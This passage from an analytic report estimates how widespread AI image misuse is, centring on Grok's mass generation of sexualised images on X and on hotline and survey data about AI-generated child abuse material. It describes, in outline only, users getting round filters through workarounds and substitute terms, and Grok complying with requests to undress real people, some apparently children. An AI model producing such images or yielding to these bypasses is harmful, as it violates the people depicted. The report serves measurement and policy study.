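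*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from one of the same databases, involving AI systems in real use between 2019 and 2025. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, and the paper criticises academic research for focusing too much on adversarial attacks. This fits the earlier finding that such attacks seldom appear among reported incidents. But the paper's classification can't confirm the nine-to-one division, because its "misuse" category combines jailbreaking with making deepfakes. The paper also counts failures in which nobody meant harm.

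The three studies are not fully independent, because all of them rely on publicly reported incidents and the last two share a database. If victims and companies tend to keep jailbreaks quiet, all three will undercount them.

### Cases in a company's own records

Companies can see evidence that reporters can't, such as the requests sent from an account, but they choose which cases to publish. In its list of operations, Microsoft labels four groups it has acted against since 2023 as "AI abuse". The groups differ in what they used AI for and in what, if anything, they had to bypass.

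| Group | Use of AI that Microsoft describes | Safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Sexual and otherwise offensive images | Access checks and content filters, allegedly |
| RedVDS | Finding targets for fraud and creating impersonation content | No bypass of a model's safeguards described |
| RaccoonO365 | Scaling up phishing campaigns | No bypass of a model's safeguards described |
| Storm-1152 | Creating fraudulent accounts and avoiding detection | Identity checks and CAPTCHA puzzles, not a model's safeguards |

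Only Storm-2139 got around restrictions on what a model may produce. Storm-1152 instead bypassed the checks that stop programs from opening accounts. It created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, who could presumably replace a banned account easily.

Of the other three, RedVDS is the closest to misuse of images and voices. It rented out cheap virtual computers. Criminals used them for fraud, along with generative AI tools that helped them pick victims and imitate people. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025, including $7.3 million that one pharmaceutical company lost. The total covers everything customers did with the computers, much of it ordinary email fraud, so it shouldn't count as damage done by AI, let alone by jailbreaks.

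Microsoft's descriptions are short and could have left out a bypass. But fraud would plausibly seldom need one, because office workers routinely ask models to write invoices and polite supplier messages, and only the sender's intention makes them criminal. Filters can recognise a nude far more easily than a dishonest purpose, so jailbreaks should matter most for recognisably prohibited content, on services that try to block it.

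### The alternatives to a jailbreak

An abuser who wants a fake nude of someone can often avoid such services. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the current situation to two releases in 2022. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April, after filtering explicit images out of the training data. It screened requests and results, suspended suspicious accounts and did not release the model's parameters. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. Its training data came from the internet and included a substantial amount of sexual material, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its filter.

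Researchers got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake intimate images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for doing so. Abusers had mostly targeted celebrities, but other developers soon produced software that could learn a person's appearance from three to five photographs, which put anyone with a few pictures online at risk.

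Nudification services put an open-weight model, or something similar, behind a website or app, so someone with no technical knowledge can get a picture within minutes without installing a model. The analysis firm Graphika, whose figures Kamachee and colleagues cite, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Microsoft's allegation against Storm-2139 concerns thousands of images over a longer period. Visitor and image counts are not directly comparable, and many visitors may have made nothing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that jailbreaking a protected service is a minor route to this kind of picture.

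Video seems to be following the same course. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of open-weight video models and measured how often each came up on sites where people share models and videos. On Civitai, one family accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the others, so its popularity with makers of explicit material there mostly reflects its general popularity. The difference was larger on Reddit, where the same family made up 40% of the search results in three explicit forums and 16% in three general ones.

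These figures cover all explicit material, much of which may not show real people. Kamachee and colleagues assume that they also indicate which tools people use to make nonconsensual images. The assumption is reasonable, since a model that can't produce nudity is of little use for making either kind of material, but the figures don't confirm it.

The number of people who use a jailbreak overstates the harm it adds if some of them would otherwise have used one of these alternatives. Suppose 100 people would use a jailbreak to make fake nudes, and 80 of them would go to a nudification site if the company fixed the weakness. The jailbreak is then responsible for the abuse committed by the other 20, and for any difference it makes to the pictures the 80 produce.

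The proportion who would switch is hard to know. Storm-2139's customers could have used open-weight models, but some allegedly paid for access to a service with filters instead. They may have lacked a powerful enough computer, preferred DALL·E's pictures or not known about the alternatives. The misuse of Grok also suggests that convenience matters, because large numbers of people made abusive images with it once they could do so with a plain request on a popular social network.

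Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when a determined person can get round them, and this is especially likely for impulsive abuse, such as a pupil making a picture of a classmate during a lunch break. A pupil who has to find a paid website and trust it with a card number may give up. Companies therefore have a reason to fix jailbreaks even if abusers can go elsewhere. If that were a good excuse for leaving a jailbreak unfixed, every provider could use it.

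Obstacles to misuse work better if they also apply to the alternatives users could switch to. Kamachee and colleagues think the best places to act are model developers and the sites that distribute models, because they are far fewer than users. But they also found a website created to archive models and content from Civitai where Civitai's moderators can't remove them.

When a protected model can do something that no freely available tool does nearly as well, few abusers can switch tools, so most of the harm done through a jailbreak would not have happened without it. Fake nudes are close to the opposite extreme, because most abusers could switch to a freely available tool.

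### Weapons and physical attacks

None of the records above links a cross-modal jailbreak to a weapon or a physical attack, although dangerous technical help is where a jailbreak could in principle add the most. Microsoft's four AI cases concern abusive images, fraud and false accounts. In the data that Marchal and colleagues collected, four entries had terrorism or extremism as the goal. Three were for fake online personas and one was for producing or spreading content in bulk. All four were propaganda work, and none involved an attack on a model.

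The absence of weapons cases is only modest evidence of safety. The news reports end in March 2024, and the police or an AI company might have good reasons not to publish the details of such a case. These cases could also be so rare that a few hundred incidents would be unlikely to include one.

To link an attack to a multimodal jailbreak, investigators would need records showing that an image, a recording or a video got the model to answer something it would otherwise have refused, and that the suspect then relied on the answer. Finding a chatbot on the suspect's phone would not be enough. Neither would a record of the suspect typing an ordinary chemistry question and getting an ordinary reply, however serious the attack. Even if the suspect did use a jailbroken answer, that would be weak evidence that the jailbreak made the attack possible if the suspect could have found the same instructions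 with a search engine.

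## How many abusive images did Grok make, and why do the counts differ?

Grok is the best-measured case of image abuse in which most users seem to have needed no jailbreak. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, it posted about 4.6 million pictures on the social network X. In three early counts, between 41% and 65% of its pictures were sexualised or showed people in very little clothing. A later study counted only explicit requests for intimate pictures of real people, and found that Grok had fulfilled such a request in about 3% of the conversations in which it made an image. That figure is lower partly because Grok's output had changed by then, and partly because the study counted a much narrower category.

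### The editing feature and the restrictions

Grok has a public account on X. In December 2025, any user could tag it in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Previously, making and spreading a fake intimate picture meant finding a tool, uploading a photograph and posting the result somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a paper by Delft University of Technology researchers, points out that a single reply on X replaced all these steps.

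xAI, which makes Grok and owned X at the time, had expanded Grok's image editing that month. On 31 December its founder, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature exploded. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an article for the New York Times.

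*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards". Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (the reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to put real people into revealing clothes. It also promised to stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, but only where such pictures are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

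French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The British regulator Ofcom followed on 12 January and California's attorney general on 14 January, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had produced no outcome by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed it.

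### Four counts, four definitions

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, gave the first count. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published their counts on 22 January. The Delft researchers collected their data later, after X introduced its restrictions.

| Count | Period | Sample | What it counted | How it classified | Result |
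|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models, with some posts checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
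| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 images | Realistic images of anyone in a sexual situation, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | An AI tool | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Delft | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | The AI model Qwen3.5, then one human reviewer | 2.94% to 3.05% |

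The New York Times and CCDH estimates cover almost the same pictures, since Grok posted 4.4 million in the nine days the newspaper studied and 4.6 million in the eleven days CCDH studied. Adding the estimates would count most of the pictures twice.

Two of the early percentages nearly agree when both are limited to women. In the AI Forensics sample, 53% of the images showed minimal attire, and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. That makes about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. The match may be partly luck, because the two samples share only one day and the newspaper looked for sexual content rather than minimal attire. The newspaper also deliberately kept its estimate conservative.

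CCDH's 65% is higher at least partly because its definition is wider. It includes men and children as well as women, and counts a fully dressed person in a sexual position. A picture like the one Musk shared of himself would count too. It is less clear how carefully people checked the results. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an AI tool sorted the sample, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Staff may have checked some or all of the tool's decisions.

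Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample of 20,000. If the sample was random, the true share would probably be within 0.7 percentage points of 65%, or about 30,000 images either way on a total of three million. A larger sample would hardly have improved the estimate, but a narrower definition of "sexualised" could have changed it by a million or more.

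Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a fifth count, which covers a single day. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in 24 hours. That is similar to the daily averages from the New York Times estimate (200,000) and CCDH's (273,000).

Comparisons with older sites are less informative. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its most popular in 2023. Grok's 1.8 million images outnumber those videos by about 40 to one, but being shown in a bikini in a still image is not the same harm as being shown in a fake sex video. The ratio is therefore much more useful for comparing how easy the two services were to use than for comparing the harm they did.

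### Images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children among its 20,000. Scaled up to everything Grok posted in the period, this gives

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

Chance matters more here because the count is only 101. The count of something rare in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10. Allowing twice that in each direction gives 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total.

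That range assumes that CCDH classified all 101 images correctly and missed none. But it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 16 or 19, especially when AI has redrawn the person. Bouchaud's results suggest that such judgements could change the count considerably. Gemini estimated that 2% of the AI Forensics images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. A manual check of those 400 or so found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young.

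AI Forensics' rate of 30 in 20,000 is less than a third of CCDH's. Applied to the same 4.62 million images, it would give about 7,000, far below the range that sampling error allows around CCDH's 23,000. AI Forensics looked at an earlier period and counted only minimal attire, so this isn't a proper alternative estimate. But it shows that the true figure could be far from 23,000 even if nobody drew a bad sample. Even 7,000 such images in 11 days would be about 640 a day.

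### How the Delft researchers got 3%

The Delft researchers wanted to know how often people used Grok to make intimate pictures of real people without consent. X had refused their request for data, so they used ten accounts to load Grok's public replies at random times each day. They collected 2,039,067 conversations this way. Grok had made images in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

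The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight multimodal model, to analyse each conversation and compare the pictures before and after the edit. It flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok had complied. One person then reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 58%. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit how many people saw the material, but the count therefore depends heavily on that person's judgement of what is intimate.

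The 1,526 cases are 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with an available image and 0.07% of all two million conversations. The second figure is smaller mostly because Grok seldom made images, so the first is the relevant one for how people used the image tool. Neither can be used to calculate a total for X, because the researchers did not know how many conversations Grok had in those five weeks.

The reviewer saw only what Qwen3.5 had flagged, so the count leaves out any case the model missed. To check how much it missed, three of the researchers had labelled 200 conversations, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged. Qwen3.5 found about 98% of the real cases in that sample, and the researchers concluded that it probably missed few. But that figure seems to reflect about one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations, and the full dataset contained more than 47,000 unflagged ones. If one in 100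 of those were a real case, there would be about 470 more, and the prevalence would be 4% instead of 3%. One missed case is too little to base an estimate on, so the number of missed cases in the full dataset could be close to zero or well over a thousand.

CCDH's 65% and Delft's 3% are based on different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't mean that abuse fell twentyfold. CCDH counted every picture of a person in swimwear, including people who don't exist and people nobody had asked Grok to undress. Delft counted only pictures that showed a real person and followed from an explicit request. The Delft researchers would probably have found far more than 3% if they had studied the first week of January, but nobody applied their definition to that week.

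### What the counts leave out

None of the three early counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the requests, so it counted an invented woman in a bikini the same way as an altered photograph of a real colleague. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images non-consensual, which goes beyond what CCDH measured.

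There is good indirect evidence that most people whose photographs Grok altered had not agreed to it. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures also cover people who only asked Grok a question, and the author of a post is not always the person in its picture. The Delft researchers looked for more direct evidence by reading how users referred to the person in the picture they wanted altered. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, users wrote as if the picture showed themselves. Leaving those out gives 1,469 cases, or 2.94%, the lower end of the Delft estimate. Users can lie about being the person in a picture, and can also ask on behalf of a friend who has agreed.

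All four counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok, and its briefing *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the great majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The briefing does not present these conversations as a random sample, so the result shows how explicit Grok's output could be but not how often people asked for it. The private images missing from the counts could be fewer than the public ones or several times as many.

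The counts also exclude deleted posts, which are more likely than other posts to have been abusive. Only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, so a researcher who began collecting that day would have missed most of them. The Delft researchers could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations. If all of those had been abusive, the prevalence would have been 5.8%. This upper limit does not account for posts that users or X removed before the researchers' accounts could see them.

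### Why the share of revealing images fell

Only AI Forensics made a before-and-after comparison using the same definition. Minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images it analysed from the turn of the year, and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took the drop to suggest that X had introduced some safeguards.

The dates make it hard to say which safeguards those were. X announced its ban on revealing edits on 14 January, after the share had fallen, so the ban can explain the fall only if X had started enforcing it earlier. The limit to paying subscribers came first, but such a limit mainly reduces the number of images rather than changing what they show. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, and had always wanted the same mix of images as everyone else, Grok would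 have posted 78% fewer images and just over half would still have shown minimal attire.

So either paying users wanted different pictures, or people's requests changed, or Grok fulfilled a smaller share of them. Requests could have changed for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as the fading of the craze that Musk's post had set off. By mid-January, police investigations and widespread public anger could also have deterred people. Some may have moved to the app or the website, where the same requests still worked and nobody else saw the result.

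Safeguards probably caused some of the fall. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still made pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. "Bikini" had been one of the most common words in the requests AI Forensics collected in December, but only 5.2% of the confirmed cases in the Delft data from February and March involved swimwear. These findings would make sense if X had blocked the best-known request and some users had switched to different ones.

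The number of abusive images may have fallen by more than their share of Grok's images did. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the posts tagging Grok in late December asked for an image, while in the Delft data Grok made an image in 2.5% of conversations. The first figure counts requests and the second counts images made, so the drop isn't exactly tenfold, but image-making had clearly become a much smaller part of what Grok did in public.

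It is not known whether things improved further after mid-January. The Delft researchers have no earlier data of their own, so they say they can't tell whether the abuse was rising or falling. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok, while xAI maintained that its new safeguards were blocking explicit deepfakes made without consent.

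### How much of it needed a bypass?

In the first weeks, users probably needed very little effort to get abusive images from Grok. AI Forensics states that users "did not need to circumvent the system" and that Grok responded to simple, direct requests. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so Grok may have had few safeguards to circumvent.

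The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit, collected about 1,600 requests that users made in one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone, according to CIR's *Grok'd*. People trying to get past a filter have to change their wording when it gets blocked, so this much repetition suggests that the plain requests worked. But CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which is more likely to catch common phrases than unusual or disguised ones.

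Even then, some users tried to get round Grok's safeguards. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. An audit of 43 incidents by a researcher named Lefkowitz, summarised in the Delft paper, identified substitute terms that users had adopted to avoid the safeguards. The audit does not give the share of requests that used such terms, and 43 incidents could not establish one. Members of the Telegram channel also jailbroke Grok, but a much larger amount of abuse probably didn't need any workaround.

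According to X, Grok had a safeguard from 14 January that should have made it refuse to put real people into revealing clothes. The Delft researchers still confirmed more than 1,500 cases after that date in which Grok made an intimate image on request. They did not separate plain requests that the safeguard missed from requests that users had reworded after a refusal, so it is hard to tell how often users got around the safeguard. They also counted only explicit requests, so their data may not include the best-disguised ones.

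They did record the kinds of change users asked for. The most common were making clothes more revealing (60% of cases), changing to a sexualised outfit (54%) and removing clothes or increasing nudity (42%). Three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change.

In 28% of cases, the user asked for a particular costume, typically attaching a second picture to show it. These requests resemble the cross-modal jailbreaks that researchers have built, but attaching a picture is also just the easiest way to describe an outfit. Nobody can tell whether the second picture bypassed a safeguard without knowing whether Grok would have refused the same request in text. These requests are probably the closest thing in the public record to cross-modal jailbreaks in ordinary misuse, but it's possible that none of them were jailbreaks.

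### The targets and the people who made the requests

In the Delft data, 86% of the cases involved a single target, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The gender figure is dependable because the model's labels for apparent gender were correct for 99.5% of the 200 targets checked. Women also made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in December, although the two studies counted different things.

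The researchers also sorted targets by their public role:

| Role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

These shares are much less certain. The model assigned the correct role only 52% of the time, and the two people who checked its work often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. The researchers regard 22.7% as a conservative figure for private individuals, because some people in the other groups may also be private. But the model could also have mistaken little-known content creators for private individuals, so the true share could be higher or lower.

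The abuse seems to have extended beyond a few famous women. The two people named most often each appeared in 28 conversations, fewer than 2% of the total. In December, Gemini had recognised a public figure in only 6% of Grok's images, and Bouchaud inferred that most of the others showed ordinary users or minor influencers. However, Gemini cannot recognise everyone with a following, and the 6% figure covers all of Grok's images, sexual or not.

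A small number of users made a large share of the abusive requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of those that asked Grok for an image. The 170 accounts that made more than one abusive request were responsible for 56% of the cases, and nine accounts were responsible for 309, or about 34 each. The true concentration is probably greater, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and would have counted many repeat users as making only one request.

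This makes account enforcement look more promising than it would against the crowd that joined in at New Year. Suspending nine accounts early on could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample. By then, X also had payment details for the people making images through Grok's account, which CIR argues makes them easier to identify and their accounts harder to replace. But 669 accounts had only one recorded case each, and unless X had punished them for something earlier, it could have stopped those requests only by getting Grok to refuse.

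### The EU ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or that make intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

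The ban can apply to a general chatbot as well as to an app built to undress people. For systems with another purpose, Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes a test with two conditions. The banned output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system must lack adequate safeguards to prevent it. Grok in early January, as AI Forensics describes it, would seem to meet both. A company with good safeguards that a skilled user occasionally defeats would have a much stronger defence, so the law appears to be aimed mainly at misuse that doesn't require bypassing safeguards.

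However, the ban would not cover everything in the January counts, because it concerns "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", whereas AI Forensics and CCDH counted images of anyone in a bikini. A large part of the three million images might therefore have been legal under it. Editing out a woman's hijab, as ChatGPT and Grok did in the Guardian's test, would presumably be legal too.

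Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics gives a reason for wanting both laws. It thinks the Digital Services Act does not currently cover Grok's own app and website, where the most explicit images came from, but the new ban applies to an AI system wherever people use it in the EU.

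On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach people through their services. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That was too soon to judge the ban, but a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which the Delft researchers cite, found that new US regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make such images.

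## What evidence would show how widespread this misuse is?

The most useful evidence would be a sample of real requests from AI companies' records, checked by outsiders, together with surveys that ask people whether someone has made abusive material of them. Only parts of this evidence are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are "remains limited". It finds little agreement among experts about the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion and sabotage, or of child sexual abuse material in schools. Hotlines, companies and survey teams publish large numbers, but they count very different things and rarely identify the model used.

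### From a request to a harm

The harm done through a service over a given period depends on five quantities:

$$H = N \times s \times p \times d \times h$$

*N* is the number of requests, *s* is the share that seek prohibited content, and *p* is the share of those that succeed. *d* is the share of successful results that people distribute, and *h* is the average harm each distributed result does. To count only the harm that required a jailbreak, one would also multiply by the share of successes in which the user got past a safeguard. The formula leaves out pictures that their makers never distribute, although an extortionist can do a lot of damage just by threatening to distribute one.

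| Quantity | What people outside the company can observe |
|---|---|
| Requests | Totals that the company chooses to publish |
| Share seeking prohibited content | Very little, except on a service that answers in public, as Grok did on X |
| Share of those that succeed | Results of their own tests, but not of users' real requests |
| Share distributed | Public posts and some forums, but not private messages |
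| Harm per case | What victims and the people who help them report |

A company that hosts a model can see users' requests and the model's replies, but it usually can't track a picture after the user saves it. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else sees the requests either.

The estimate of harm is a product of five quantities, so their errors multiply too. If researchers knew each quantity only to within a factor of three, and all the errors ran in the same direction, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 243. Even a very accurate attack success rate would remove at most one of those factors of three.

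### What companies report

A company's logs are the best single source of evidence because they can contain the request, the reply and the account. But companies mostly publish enforcement figures, which count only the misuse they noticed. A company can therefore report no misuse because it never looked for any, and its figures will rise if it starts looking harder.

OpenAI's reports of child sexual exploitation show how hard such figures are to interpret. According to TechStory, the company sent 75,027 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2025, up 79-fold from 947 a year earlier. The number of items covered by the reports rose only about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. Part of the increase in reports came from how OpenAI grouped the items, because the average fell from between three and four items per report to about one. ChatGPT's weekly users also rose from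 200 million to 700 million in roughly the same period, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the number of items per user rose six- to sevenfold.

Even that doesn't show how much abusive material ChatGPT produced, because OpenAI reports both uploads and requests, as *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes. The figures can include people who upload existing photographs of abuse and people whose requests the model refuses. The totals therefore combine attempts and successes, which the formula above separates.

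Companies' threat reports, such as Microsoft's on Storm-2139, describe selected cases in more detail, but these cases can't show how often misuse occurs. The reports can provide some evidence about how widely the content spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI providers that investigated influence operations run with their models found little sign that people had widely shared the content. It also cites a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That share would be too low if the classification missed convincing fakes.

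### 1.5 million reports to a US hotline

US companies have to report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also takes reports from the public. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* links 1.5 million of them to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon AI Services, which had found possible abuse material in datasets for training AI models. Amazon's reports didn't concern anything a user had asked a model to make, and they contained no information that could help the police find an offender or a victim.

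Without Amazon's reports, the total is a little over 400,000. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides them up:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Other abuse material found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and typed prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users using AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no text prompts included | 145,000+ |
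| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to classify | 200,000+ |

NCMEC's yearly report mentions 182,000 cases of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material, which matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. So only the 7,000, about 4% of the total, clearly involve finished AI material, and some of those people may have possessed it without making it.

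The 30,000 attempts are the closest thing to a public count of multimodal requests for prohibited content, since each combined a file with typed words. But NCMEC doesn't report how many succeeded or how many users disguised what they wanted. For the unclassified 145,000, it is hard to tell what users were asking for. This group is bigger than all the others combined, and its size is uncertain, since an earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put it at 133,000.

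The total had been 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) puts the increase to 400,000 at more than 8,400% in two years. With Amazon's reports included, the increase would be almost 32,000%. Neither percentage measures growth in the number of abusive images that people made, because most of the 2025 reports either describe something else or are too vague to classify.

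NCMEC's totals also depend heavily on how companies report. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% after a 2024 law required companies to send them, and NCMEC considers the higher number a more realistic picture of what was already happening. Better reporting could likewise raise the AI figures without any increase in misuse. At 12 companies, including Grok's developer xAI, more than half of the reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC did notice significant improvements from xAI, Amazon and one other company early in 2026.

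Companies also rarely mark files as AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they did so for just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. The published categories don't show which models were used. NCMEC publishes the number of reports from each company, but the company that finds an image may not be the one whose model made it. For example, a social network might report an image that someone made at home with an open-weight model.

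### One year, four trends

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, classifies individual images and videos, so its figures are a better guide to AI output than a count of reports. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse.

The problem grew slowly, quickly or not at all that year, depending on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gave a 14% increase in images and videos, and a month later IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gave a much larger increase in the number of reports containing them. In the table below, the 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the 14% increase.

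| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing them | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. Some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child, so a single prolific offender could change any of these figures except perhaps the number of reports.

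The fall in AI-generated child sexual abuse images didn't last. IWF (2026) found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

AI-generated images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, but the true share is probably higher. Analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI or if its creator has revealed how they made it, according to Euronews (2026). Better image generators make fewer mistakes, and some images now look so real that analysts recognise them as fake only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. The count could therefore fall as the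 technology improves, even while the real number rises.

Image files sometimes contain data that identify the model and other software used to make them, but offenders can remove this data. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also cannot see most material on offline devices and in encrypted networks.

Another IWF figure comes from reports by the children pictured. Children in the UK used a service called Report Remove to send 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The count also leaves out children who don't know that a fake exists or don't report it, and publicity about the service could raise the number without any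 increase in abuse.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline or the police, whichever tool the abuser used. In a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That figure is presumably an estimate for all children in those countries, based on far fewer interviews. In some of the countries, according to UNICEF, 1 in 25 children were affected. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) gives the rate as roughly 1 in 25 without limiting it to those countries, which makes the worst-affected countries look typical.

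The other main survey figures are the 2.2% of people in ten countries and the 1 in 17 US teenagers mentioned at the start. Another survey found that 15% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornographic images, but this measures exposure, and thousands of people can see the same image.

With more than 16,000 respondents in the ten-country survey, sampling error would usually move the 2.2% by only about 0.2 percentage points. Mistaken answers are a bigger problem for rare experiences. If 1% of the people who had never been victims misread the question or ticked the wrong box, they would account for almost half of the 2.2%. The survey also misses victims who don't know that someone has made a fake of them, which pushes the figure down.

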